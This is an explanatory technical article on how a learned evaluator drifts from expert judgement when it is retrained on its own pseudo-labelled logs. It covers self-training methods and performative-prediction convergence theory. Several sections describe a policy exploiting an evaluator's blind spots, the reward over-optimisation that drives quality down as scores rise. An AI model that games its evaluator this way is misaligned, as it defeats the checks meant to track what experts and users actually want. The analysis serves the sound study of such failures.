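# Performative drift when an evaluator is retrained on unlabelled logs from the AI policy it scores

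## What is the loop, and what counts as drift?

Performative drift in AI training is a learned judge's gradual departure from the human judgement it should reproduce, caused by the judge's influence on its own training data. The subject combines the theory of performative prediction, which studies models that change the data they later learn from, with the common practice of training one AI model on scores from another.

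The *evaluator* is a model that takes an output x, such as an answer to a medical question or a mathematical proof, and returns a score h(x). Examples include reward models, which developers train to predict what people prefer, and AI judges that grade text against written criteria. The *policy* is the AI model that produces the outputs, and its developers train it to score well with the evaluator. *Logs* are recorded policy outputs that no expert has labelled. An *expert label* is a judgement by a trusted human assessor, and f*(x) is the average expert judgement of x. If the labels are yes or no, f*(x) is the share of experts who would approve. An evaluator is useful to the extent that h(x) stays close to f*(x).

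### One round

A *round* is one pass of the loop. First the evaluator scores a batch of the policy's outputs. A training algorithm, often reinforcement learning, then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The updated policy answers users' questions or practice problems, and the developers log its outputs. Finally they retrain the evaluator on these logs, together with any expert labels they have, and the next round starts with the new evaluator. Since no expert has labelled the logs, their labels usually come from the evaluator itself, and these are called *pseudo-labels*.

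Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe a loop of this kind at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They collected 17,503 proof problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample of the proofs 1, 0.5 or 0. They trained an evaluator, which they call a verifier, to predict these scores, and used its predictions as the reward for a proof-writing policy. As the policy improved, it wrote proofs whose flaws the verifier could miss on a single reading, and they used those proofs to train the next verifier. At first, human experts labelled these proofs with help from the verifier's list of suspected errors. In the last two iterations, the human annotators were entirely replaced by an automated procedure that ran the verifier repeatedly and checked its objections.

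The automated labelling seems to have worked. Shao and colleagues state that quality checks found the labels well aligned with expert judgement, and experts who graded the system's best proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad accepted five of six. So closing the loop need not do harm, at least over two iterations and in a field where a careful reader can point to the line that fails. Some loops run for longer, or in fields where errors are harder to locate. The labels could also match expert judgement well overall but poorly on some rare kind of proof.

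### Why developers train on logs

The logs are unlabelled mainly because expert labels are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026), a paper on the reliability of AI judges, puts labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers assessed AI-written legal work, and the paper values their time at about $48,500. The Japanese medical benchmark *JHealthBench-L* (2026) paid physicians about 11,000 yen per case for 80 cases, each planned to take an hour, while its automated grader made about 7,300 judgements an hour on one graphics processor. A physician's case includes writing it and two reviews, whereas a machine judgement is one grading decision, but no plausible correction for this difference would close the gap. Expert-labelled sets therefore stay small. The proof verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) was trained on roughly 2,000 expert annotations, many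 for cases the developers chose because an earlier verifier's output was uncertain.

Logs, by contrast, accumulate as a by-product of running the policy. *Semi-supervised learning* can make use of them because it trains one model on labelled and unlabelled examples together. The survey *Deep Learning Approaches for Medical Imaging Under Varying Degrees of Label Availability* (2025) notes that these methods often depend on the extra assumption that the structure of the data holds some information about the right labels. For instance, if similar examples tend to deserve the same label, a model can use a few labelled examples to infer the labels of many others.

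A reward model can improve substantially by training on labels it generates itself. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on 43,750 labelled comparisons, one sixteenth of their data, and it reached 68.8% accuracy on a standard test. The model then labelled the remaining comparisons and was trained on the labels it was most confident about. Three iterations of this raised its accuracy to 84.2%. Training on all the true labels gave 86.2%, so a developer has little reason to pay for labelling the rest of the data.

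This result may not carry over to the loop, because He and colleagues used a fixed pool of unlabelled comparisons that existed before the reward model did. The model's mistakes could affect the labels on that pool but not its contents. In the loop, the policy trains on the evaluator's scores and then writes the next batch of logs, so the evaluator's mistakes can affect both the logs and their labels.

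### Performativity

A prediction is *performative* when acting on it changes the thing predicted. Economists have argued about this since the 1920s. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalized it mathematically for machine learning, with data that depend on the model in use.

Video recommendation is an everyday example of the loop. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes a platform whose model predicts that a visitor will like a certain video. The platform displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to click on it. That click then enters the next training set as evidence that the prediction was right. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a forecast of light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it.

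Telling whether such feedback is changing something over time requires comparing rounds of the loop with each other, because a single snapshot is easy to misread. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, simulated recommenders that retrain at intervals, using purchase records from Amazon and listening records from Last.fm. At the end of the simulations, individual users' consumption could be more varied in those where users followed recommendations more often. But within a single simulation, with that rate held fixed, individual variety fell over time under every recommender they tried.

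A recommender at least gets its labels from people. Prominent placement makes a click more likely, but visitors can still scroll past, and the data records that too. When an evaluator retrains on pseudo-labelled logs, people don't supply those labels, so any correction has to come from the expert labels.

### What can change

When a model influences its own training data, several different things may be changing, and the word "drift" tends to cover all of them.

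One thing the loop can change is *which outputs appear* in the logs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) gives the example of a speech recogniser that works badly for non-native speakers. They stop using it, so the new recordings don't include them, and the next version is trained only on native speakers. In the evaluator's loop, the policy's training changes the logs by making high-scoring kinds of output more common and low-scoring kinds rarer.

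Another is *which labels the outputs receive*. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a hospital model that flags patients at high risk of readmission. The flag triggers preventive care, and some of those patients stay well, so the records now contain different outcomes for patients with the same features. In that example the patients' actual outcomes change, whereas in the evaluator's loop the label for a given answer can change even if experts' opinion of it stays the same, because the evaluator supplied the label.

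The last is what the training data lead the evaluator to score highly. We call this the *evaluator's target* and define it as the scoring function that a model with unlimited capacity would learn from unlimited data of the same kind as the current training data. This definition excludes the small variations that any retrained model shows because its training data are a random sample.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows why the target can stay still while the logs change a great deal. Suppose that training minimises squared error. The loss at output x is then w(x) times the average of (h(x) − y)² over the labels y attached to x in the data, where w(x) measures how often x appears. The score that minimises this loss is the average label at x, and because w(x) only scales the loss, changing it does not change that score as long as w(x) is not zero. A policy could therefore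 write a hundred times as many sonnets without moving the target for sonnets, provided that the average label on each sonnet stays the same. In the loop, that condition can easily fail because the additional sonnets arrive with the evaluator's labels and not the experts'.

### Drift, and two things that resemble it

The research literature uses "performative drift" broadly. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any change in a data stream that a predictive model causes, and calls changes with other causes "intrinsic drift". By that definition, if a policy starts writing longer answers after an update, the change already counts as drift, even if every answer still gets the score that experts would give it.

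For an evaluator, it is more useful to define *drift* narrowly, as movement of the evaluator's target away from expert judgement over rounds of retraining. Movement towards expert judgement, which the builders wanted, does not count, and neither does a shift in the logs that leaves the target unchanged. The definition also holds expert judgement fixed, because if doctors revise a guideline, the gap between them and the evaluator may widen for reasons unrelated to the loop.

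Suppose an evaluator starts with 1,000 expert labels, each a yes or no to one answer. Of these, 990 concern ordinary answers and 10 concern answers in an unusual style, such as dialogue. Experts approved 3 of the 10, but ten labels give only a rough idea of what experts would say about many such answers. Because these labels make up only 1% of the expert data, the evaluator could misjudge the style badly and still agree with nearly all its expert labels. Assume that its first version makes this mistake and rates the dialogues too highly.

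If the developers retrain the evaluator in every round and it gives dialogues the same excessive score each time, the error *persists* but there is no drift. The error may be harmful, but the evaluator is no more wrong in the tenth round than in the second. Self-labelling can easily have this result. He and colleagues point out that a model trained on all its own pseudo-labels, without any selection among them, performs just as it did before.

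Now suppose that the developers never retrain the evaluator. Training still steers the policy towards dialogues that the evaluator scores too generously, so the logs fill up with dialogues that experts would mostly reject, and quality falls as scores rise. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it. AI researchers call it reward over-optimisation. Users suffer, but h(x) is the same as before for every x, so the policy has *exploited* an unchanged evaluator. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions that performative prediction is not merely Goodhart's law under another name. The frozen evaluator is a fair example of the difference, because Goodhart's law applies to it even though no retraining takes place.

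In the example, the evaluator drifts only if the dialogues come back as training data with labels that push it further from the experts' view. The policy writes more of these dialogues, the evaluator labels them, and the average label on a dialogue in the training set is further from that view than it was one round earlier. Whether this happens depends partly on how the evaluator turns its scores into labels and how much weight the 10 expert labels keep.

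*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes a very similar failure in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a policy on a reward model. The policy exploits the reward model's blind spots, and retraining on the resulting outputs reinforces the errors. But the labels in the paper's simulations come from the true measure of quality, so every label is right. This failure is particularly likely when the reward model is too small to represent that measure and must score some outputs wrongly to fit others. A model of unlimited capacity would learn the correct scores from the same data, so the fitted evaluator has moved while its target has stayed the same. From outside, this can look identical to a failure caused by wrong labels, because in both cases the scores for some kind of output gradually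 move away from what experts would say. A larger evaluator might well fix the failure in the paper, but it would only fit wrong labels more closely.

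## How does an evaluator learn from logs that nobody has labelled?

The basic method is *self-training*, which dates from the 1960s. A model trains on a few true labels, labels the rest of the data itself, and then trains on both sets of labels. He et al. used a version called Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling to train a reward model that nearly matched one trained on all the true labels. Most later methods change one or two steps of self-training.

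### Self-training step by step

The evaluator here is a language model that reads a question with two answers, A and B, and predicts which answer a person would prefer. He and colleagues improve it as follows:

1. Train the model on the comparisons that have true labels.
2. Let it predict a winner for every unlabelled comparison. The prediction becomes the pseudo-label, so if the model gives A a probability of 0.83, the label is simply "A".
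3. Keep a pseudo-label only if the model gave the predicted winner a probability of at least 0.8. This is the *confidence threshold*.
4. Train again on all the true labels plus the pseudo-labels that passed.
5. Go back to step 2 with the new model. He and colleagues ran three iterations.

In step 4 they restart from the original language model, because a second pass over the same data tends to cause overfitting. They also discard the old pseudo-labels and make new ones each time. A mistake can therefore pass from one version of the evaluator to the next only through the pseudo-labels.

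The true labels stay in the training set, but their share shrinks as the model grows more confident and more comparisons pass the threshold. For Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, true labels made up 46% of the training set in the first iteration, 15% in the second and 12% in the third.

The test was RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 comparisons on which guessing scores 50%. The table gives the average score and the score for one category, Chat Hard, where the better answer tends to be the simpler one.

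| Model | Test | Before self-training | After three iterations | With all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Average | 68.83 | 84.19 | 86.21 |
| Llama3-8B | Chat Hard | 40.79 | 59.21 | 65.35 |
| Gemma-2B | Average | 52.44 | 62.54 | 65.76 |
| Gemma-2B | Chat Hard | 35.96 | 35.65 | 37.50 |
| PairRM | Average | 58.03 | 70.12 | not tested |
| PairRM | Chat Hard | 53.29 | 42.98 | not tested |

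These are small models from 2024, so their absolute scores are of historical interest, but the pattern is still informative. Llama3-8B started with one sixteenth of the true labels, and self-training helped it about as much as having four times as many labels, since one quarter of the labels gave 83.72 without any self-training. That is a real saving in labels, but the gain is less impressive than it looks because labels beyond the first quarter would have added little anyway.

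Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, started with a quarter of the labels and did worse than chance on Chat Hard both before and after self-training. It did hardly better when trained on all the true labels. He and colleagues explain that the ordinary Chat category favours longer answers, and that a small model has trouble learning the preferences in both categories.

The result for PairRM is more worrying. Its makers had already trained it to predict preferences, so He and colleagues gave it no true labels and trained it only on labels it produced itself. Its average score rose by 12 points, mostly because its score on safety questions more than doubled. However, its score on Chat Hard fell from slightly above chance to well below it. This is only one small model, but the result shows that self-training can improve an evaluator on average while making it worse at judging one kind of answer.

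All three models learned from fixed pools of data. Llama3-8B and Gemma-2B used eight public datasets with about 700,000 comparisons, and PairRM used another public dataset. After self-training, He and colleagues used the Gemma evaluator to train a policy, which GPT-4 rated at 2.29, against 1.76 for a policy trained with the evaluator from before self-training. They never added the policy's answers to the evaluator's training data.

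### Soft labels, hard labels and thresholds

The pseudo-labels in step 2 are *hard*, meaning that the evaluator rounds its probability to 1 ("yes") or 0 ("no"). A *soft* pseudo-label is the unrounded probability. If the evaluator scores an answer at 0.6, the soft label is 0.6 and the hard label is 1.

Training on soft labels alone changes nothing. A model that predicts yes or no usually minimises the cross-entropy loss

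−y log h(x) − (1 − y) log(1 − h(x)),

where y is the label. The slope of this loss, taken with respect to the model's raw output before its conversion to a probability, is h(x) − y. If y is the evaluator's own current score, the slope is zero and training has no reason to move the score in either direction. This is true of every log at once, so a million soft-labelled logs leave the evaluator exactly where it was.

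A hard label rounds the score of 0.6 up to y = 1, so the slope is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and training pushes the score up. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, call this rounding "label sharpening" and argue that self-training needs it. They also show that it may not be enough, because a model's verdicts already match its own hard labels, so training can reduce the loss by making every score more extreme without changing any verdict. To prevent this, they add *regularisation*, a limit on the size of the model's weights.

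This helps to explain the claim by He and colleagues that a model trained on all its own pseudo-labels performs as it did before, even though those labels are hard. The model's scores can change while its verdicts stay the same. Suppose 60% of experts would approve an answer, so the correct score, f*(x), is 0.6. If no expert has labelled that answer, hard labels shift the evaluator's target for it to 1. A test that checks only verdicts would show no change, but the policy would now earn full reward for an answer that 40% of experts would reject.

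The evaluator's verdicts can change because the threshold excludes logs that it scores with low confidence. The next version then scores those logs by generalizing from the ones that were kept. For example, an evaluator may be confident about a long proof but not confident about a terse one with the same argument. After training on the long proof, it may score the terse one correctly too. This works only if similar outputs deserve similar labels, and a policy trained to get high scores could undermine that assumption.

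*LEASE* (2024) updates a reward model while the policy is learning, and keeps a pseudo-label only if the model's confidence is high and a separate estimate of its uncertainty is low. *SemiReward* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a second network to predict the quality of each pseudo-label, but its experiments cover general tasks such as image and text classification, not language reward models.

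How hard the labels should be seems to depend on the number of self-training iterations. *The Role of Pseudo-labels in Self-training Linear Classifiers* (2022) finds that, for simple classifiers on artificial data, it is best to take large steps when there are few iterations, using fairly hard labels and a filter. In that setting, soft labels become essential when there are many iterations, because they keep each step small. The self-training by He and colleagues stopped after three iterations. An evaluator that retrains on logs every month would pass that number in its first year, so their combination of hard labels and a threshold may not suit it.

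### Confirmation bias

Rounding also lets an evaluator learn from its own mistakes as if they were correct labels. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *confirmation bias* for a model's overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong prediction makes the model more confident in it, and therefore harder to correct.

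Arazo and colleagues tested pseudo-labelling on image classification. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, plain pseudo-labelling with 4,000 true labels gave an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which makes a network's predictions less confident, cut this to 7.16%. With only 500 true labels, the error rate was 32.10% even with blending. Arazo and colleagues point out that a training batch of 100 images then contains about one true label, so the network trains almost entirely on its own predictions. To fix this, they set a minimum number of true labels for every batch. *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022) likewise finds that confirmation bias gets worse as labels become fewer, and that the accuracy of the earliest pseudo-labels matters most.

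Soft labels limit the damage. *Self-Training with Differentiable Teacher* (2021) points out that a hard label hides the uncertainty of the model that made it, while a wrong soft label still carries some information. But soft labels have the weakness described above. Arazo and colleagues used them and found they needed an extra loss term that pushes each prediction towards a single class, which partly restores the rounding. Without that term, the network could get stuck for lack of guidance.

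He and colleagues acknowledge that if true labels are scarce, the first model may produce poor pseudo-labels and the errors may spread, but they write that the confidence threshold "substantially mitigates this issue". Their evidence is that Gemma-2B became better calibrated over the three iterations, especially at high confidence. When a well-calibrated model assigns a probability of 90% to its predictions, about 90% of them are correct. Gemma-2B's growing confidence therefore seems to have been largely justified.

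This is a reasonable answer for the pool as a whole, but relying on it in the loop has two problems. First, Gemma-2B was underconfident before this training. Hard labels push scores towards 0 and 1, which would help an underconfident model but could easily harm a calibrated one. Second, the calibration curve pools all kinds of comparison. In the earlier example, only 10 of the evaluator's 1,000 expert labels were for answers written as dialogue. If it scores a typical dialogue at 0.85 when only 30% of experts would approve, the 0.8 threshold won't remove the error, because it only filters out low-confidence scores. The label becomes 1, and the next version learns that dialogues are excellent. If dialogues are 1% of the data, the mistake would barely change the calibration curve.

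### Labelling the policy's own answers

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to the loop because its unlabelled data come from the policy itself. The policy writes 64 answers to each prompt, and the evaluator picks the best and the worst (the name is short for "best-of-N and worst-of-N"). This pair becomes a new training comparison, with the best answer as the winner. The method therefore creates comparisons that the evaluator is confident about, rather than waiting for them to occur, as He and colleagues do.

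The selection is essential. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, the starting evaluator agreed with 70.9% of human comparisons. When Pace and colleagues added pairs of ordinary samples that the evaluator had labelled itself, agreement fell to 70.2%. When they instead added pairs made of the best and worst of 64 samples, it rose to 72.5%. They also took the summary that the evaluator scored highest among 64 and used a separate model, trained on other human comparisons, to judge whether it was better than an ordinary summary. The top-scored summary won 85.2% of the time with the starting evaluator and 90.4% after training on the best-and-worst pairs.

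Pace and colleagues support this with a theorem. If the evaluator's estimate of how likely people are to prefer one answer to another is never off by more than ε, then, as the number of samples grows, the label on the best-worst pair is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. An ε of 0.1 guarantees at least 80%. Because ε is the largest error on any pair of answers, not the average, an evaluator that is off by 0.4 only on dialogues has a guarantee of just 20%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

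Picking the highest-scoring of many answers also tends to select answers that the evaluator overrates. If the evaluator overrates dialogues and one of the 64 answers is a dialogue, it will probably score highest, and the pair then enters the training data as evidence that dialogues are better. Pace and colleagues expected this kind of problem to appear as the number of samples grew, but they saw no sign of it up to 64, at least in their overall measures.

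Pace and colleagues also ran the whole loop, training the policy on the new evaluator, sampling from the updated policy, labelling those samples and retraining the evaluator, with human labels always making up half of its training data. The evaluator's accuracy gains on human comparisons became smaller, but its favourites among 64 answers became significantly better. They think the second result matters more, because the human comparisons involve answers that the policy would rarely write. They may well be right, but a learned model judged the favourites, and the smaller accuracy gains would also be expected if the evaluator were slowly moving away from human judgement on answers outside the policy's usual range. Fresh human labels on the new policy's answers could have settled the question.

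Some methods don't use a separate evaluator. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) describes an earlier method, SPA, in which the policy writes new answers in every iteration and labels them with a reward derived from its own probabilities. Any blind spot in the policy therefore affects both the answers and their labels. The paper's own method avoids this by labelling single answers from an existing dataset as good or bad, depending on whether their score exceeds a learned cutoff.

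### Tying confidence to true labels

*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also labels single answers, and does more to keep the evaluator close to what people chose. Its evaluators are personal, so the same answer can get different scores for different users, and each user supplies only a few dozen comparisons. The first iteration uses only these true labels. *PerSPL* then fits a curve for each user that converts the evaluator's score into a probability that the user would prefer the answer. It fits this curve only to the true labels, so the evaluator's own guesses can't inflate its confidence. Answers with a high probability become "yes" examples, answers with a low one become "no" examples, and the rest are left out.

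After each iteration they replace all the pseudo-labels and restart the evaluator from random values. The restart affects only a small final layer, because the existing reward model beneath it stays fixed. The weight they give to the true labels probably matters more. In the main experiments, true labels get 60% to 80% of the combined weight on true and pseudo-labels, no matter how many unlabelled answers there are. He et al. instead weighted the two kinds of label by their number of examples, which gave true labels 12% of the combined weight.

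Even so, pseudo-labels did harm until Xu and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the average of each pair of scores towards zero. A comparison only teaches the evaluator which of two answers to the same question should score higher. The evaluator could score the answers to one question 101 and 100, and the answers to another 1 and 0, and rank both pairs correctly. But a single cutoff for all questions, such as 50, would then label the bad answer to the first question "good" and the good answer to the second "bad". For users whose comparisons were in the main training data, adding pseudo-labels lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 6.5 points without the penalty and raised it by 0.5 to 1.8 points with it. When Xu and colleagues trained on true labels only, the penalty changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so testing the evaluator before self-training would not have revealed the problem.

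The curve takes only the score as input, so it gives the same probability to a dialogue and an ordinary answer with the same score. If a user's few comparisons include no dialogues, the procedure cannot detect that the evaluator overrates dialogues.

### When the answers change between iterations

A policy's answers change from one training round to the next. Xu and colleagues tested a similar change by varying which language models wrote the unlabelled answers. Pseudo-labels added 3.21 points of accuracy when the same models had written the labelled answers, and 0.66 points when entirely different models had. The gain stayed positive in both cases, which is encouraging, but none of these models had been trained to score well with the evaluator.

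Kumar and colleagues studied self-training on data that keep changing, with no new true labels. They trained a classifier to tell male from female pupils in American high-school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% accurate on portraits from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the later portraits raised this to 77%, while self-training through the intervening years in order raised it to 84%, because each step was small enough for most of the pseudo-labels to be right.

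They also proved that errors can grow exponentially as the shifts accumulate. In the worst case they construct, a classifier's loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, can rise from 0.01 to 0.5 after 14 shifts, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Keeping expert labels in the training set gives an evaluator some protection that this classifier lacks, at least for the kinds of output those labels cover.

Whether adapting in small steps helps also depends on how the data changes. It helped when each example changed a little, as hairstyles do from one year to the next. It did not help when Kumar and colleagues gradually mixed in more pictures from the final period, because those pictures were still just as unfamiliar and only their number grew. A policy that discovers a new kind of dialogue and writes more of it in each round changes its logs much like this second case.

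## When does retraining on data that the model has influenced converge?

An evaluator's scores change the logs it is later retrained on, so each retraining alters the data for the next one. This differs from the school portrait experiment by Kumar and colleagues, where hairstyles changed for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Perdomo and colleagues, who introduced the framework of performative prediction, found conditions under which repeated retraining of this kind is guaranteed to converge. The evaluator's loop probably violates several of them, but the theory still helps in working out what could go wrong.

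### The framework

Perdomo and colleagues describe a model by its parameters θ (the weights, for a neural network). The *distribution map* takes a model θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. In one of their examples, a bank charges higher interest to applicants whom its model rates as risky. The higher rate makes these applicants more likely to default, so a different model would have led to different records. In the evaluator's loop, θ is the evaluator, and D(θ) is the distribution of training data that results from training the policy on the evaluator's scores, collecting the logs and labelling them.

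If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on an example z, its *performative risk* is its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model with the lowest performative risk is *performatively optimal*. It is hard to find, because changing θ changes both the predictions and the data, and developers rarely know D. What they usually do is simpler. They collect data under the current model, fit the best model to those data, deploy it and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues call this *repeated risk minimisation*:

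θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it produces returns it unchanged. No other model has a lower loss on that data. Another model might still have a lower loss on the data it would produce than the stable model has on its own.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem uses three numbers. The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data distribution can change when the model changes. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. If the model changes by 0.1, the data may change by at most 0.1 × ε. *Strong convexity* γ is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. *Smoothness* L is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss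 changes when the model or an example changes.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that when any two models are each retrained on the data they produce, the distance between the retrained models is at most εL/γ times the distance between the original ones. If ε is below γ/L, this factor is less than 1, so there is exactly one stable model and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Convergence is *linear*, meaning that each round reduces the remaining distance by at least a constant factor. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold.

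Each condition is necessary in the sense that retraining can fail to converge without it. Strong convexity matters because it prevents a small change in the data from moving the best model far. Suppose the loss is linear in θ, equal to Lyθ with L positive and θ between −1 and 1, and every data point y equals ε times the deployed model. If the deployed model is 0.01, the data are slightly positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes the data negative, so the best model becomes 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. This happens for any positive ε, however small, even though a stable model exists at 0.

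Smoothness prevents a small change in the data from changing the loss's slope so much that the best model moves a long way. Many ordinary losses are smooth but not strongly convex. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point out that squared error and logistic loss, probably the two most common losses in machine learning, are not strongly convex on each example for a linear model. Adding a penalty on large weights makes them strongly convex.

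### A worked case: estimating a mean

The role of ε is easiest to see when the model is a single number θ that predicts the average of the data. With the loss (θ − y)², both γ and L equal 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Let the mean of the data be 1 + εθ. It would be 1 if the model had no influence. The best prediction is the mean, so each round of retraining gives

θₜ₊₁ = 1 + εθₜ.

Starting from θ = 0, the model changes as follows:

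| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 4 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 13.19 |

At ε = 0.5, the model converges to 2, and each round of retraining halves the remaining distance. At ε = 1, there is no stable model, because the data mean is always one more than the prediction. At ε = 1.5, there is a stable model at −2, where the prediction equals the mean of the data it produces, but retraining moves a model that starts anywhere else further away, increasing the distance by half each round.

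The model that converges to 2 correctly estimates the mean of the data it has produced, but without its influence the mean would have been 1.

The stable model can be solved for by hand when there is one parameter, but the problem can become intractable when there are many. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εL/γ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model. It is a worst-case result, so some problems above the threshold will be easy, but a developer can't assume theirs is one of them.

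### Stable, optimal and correct

In the mean example, the stable model is also performatively optimal, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the two can differ. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. Under squared error, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

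Suppose μ = 0.1, ε = 0.2 and X = 1. Without the forecast's influence, the coin would land heads 60% of the time.

| Model | Forecast of heads | Actual share of heads | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.2344 |
| Optimal | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |

The stable model's forecast is exactly right for the coin that it produces. The optimal model's forecast overstates the coin's bias, but it also makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, which lowers the loss slightly more than the error raises it.

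An evaluator needs to estimate f*(x), the share of experts who would approve an answer. This corresponds to the 60% in the example, and the evaluator's scores should not affect it. The stable model misses the 60% by 2.5 points and the optimal model by 6.7. So performative optimality is no better than stability as a goal for an evaluator, and in this example it is worse. An evaluator could lower its performative risk by giving high scores to answers whose labels are easy to predict, but how predictable a label is has little to do with whether experts would approve the answer.

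Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is at most 2Kε/γ, if the loss is γ-strongly convex and changes by at most K for each unit of change in the data. So the two are close when ε, the strength of the model's influence on the data, is small.

This offers limited reassurance, because K can be large. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a case in which every data point z equals εθ and the loss is −Lθz + (γ/2)θ². With L = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to 0, as the theorem guarantees. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst possible model. In this example, the same is true whenever ε lies between γ/(2L) and γ/L. When ε is below γ/(2L) and a further condition holds on how the data change with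 the model, Miller and colleagues prove that the performative risk is convex, which makes the optimal model much easier to find.

### Which conditions can be relaxed?

The original theorem limits how the data respond to a model's parameters. In the evaluator's loop nothing responds to the weights as such, only to the scores. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore let the data depend on the predictions. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the predictions, which squared error is, even when the model is a neural network. Retraining converges linearly if

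√(Cε) · M/γ < 1,

where M is the steepest slope of the loss and C limits how much the frequencies of different inputs can change. If the model can't represent every function that averaging two of its possible predictions would give, which is the usual case for a neural network, the guarantee is weaker. The left side must be below ½, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood is smaller if the network can approximate the ideal predictions more closely.

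Mofakhami and colleagues' convergence guarantee requires a stricter measure of how far the data move than the earth mover's distance. They use the χ² divergence, which divides the squared change in each example's frequency by the old frequency and adds up the results. An example that goes from rare to common therefore counts heavily, and one that goes from impossible to possible makes the divergence infinite. They show that if the earth mover's distance were used instead, retraining could alternate between two models forever. In a simulation with records of loan applicants, people whom a small neural network rated as risky were more likely to swap details that are easy to change, such as their number of credit lines. Retraining converged in the settings where the theory guaranteed it.

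Farina and Perdomo drop the limits on how the data responds to the model, but they reach a different kind of stability. They consider learning algorithms with *low regret*, whose total loss over T rounds is not much higher than that of the best single model in hindsight. Suppose a developer runs such an algorithm and then, for each new case, picks one of the T models uniformly at random. Farina and Perdomo prove that this *mixture* is approximately stable under any distribution map, even a discontinuous one. On the data that the mixture produces, no fixed model's expected loss is below the mixture's by more than the regret divided by T. This gap shrinks towards zero as T grows.

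In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number between 0 and 1, and every data point is 0 if the model is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. No model is stable, and retraining on only the latest data gives 1, 0, 1, 0 without end. Farina and Perdomo instead retrain on all the data so far. Starting from 1, the next models are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. They approach ½, which happens to be performatively optimal, although the data keep flipping between 0 and 1.

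The result guarantees stability only for the mixture of models, not for the newest model or any other single model in the sequence. It therefore doesn't cover a developer who trains only on the latest logs and deploys only the latest evaluator. A stable mixture can also still have high performative risk.

Often only part of the data depends on the model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026), a share α of each round's data comes from an outside source that the model can't affect. If α is constant, the condition for convergence relaxes to ε < γ/((1 − α)L), so an outside share of one half doubles the limit on the sensitivity ε. In the mean example with ε = 1.5, suppose that half of the data comes from a source with a mean of 1. The overall mean becomes 1 + 0.75θ, and retraining now converges instead of diverging, but it converges to 4, which is not very close to 1.

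If the outside source also changes over time, the stable model moves and retraining has to follow it. Lee and Zrnic simulated this with credit records. A larger outside share kept the retrained models closer in performance to the stable ones when the outside population stayed the same, but left them further apart when the population was redrawn at random every round. Expert labels are the natural outside source for an evaluator, and the simulation suggests that they would help convergence less if the kinds of answer they covered changed greatly from round to round.

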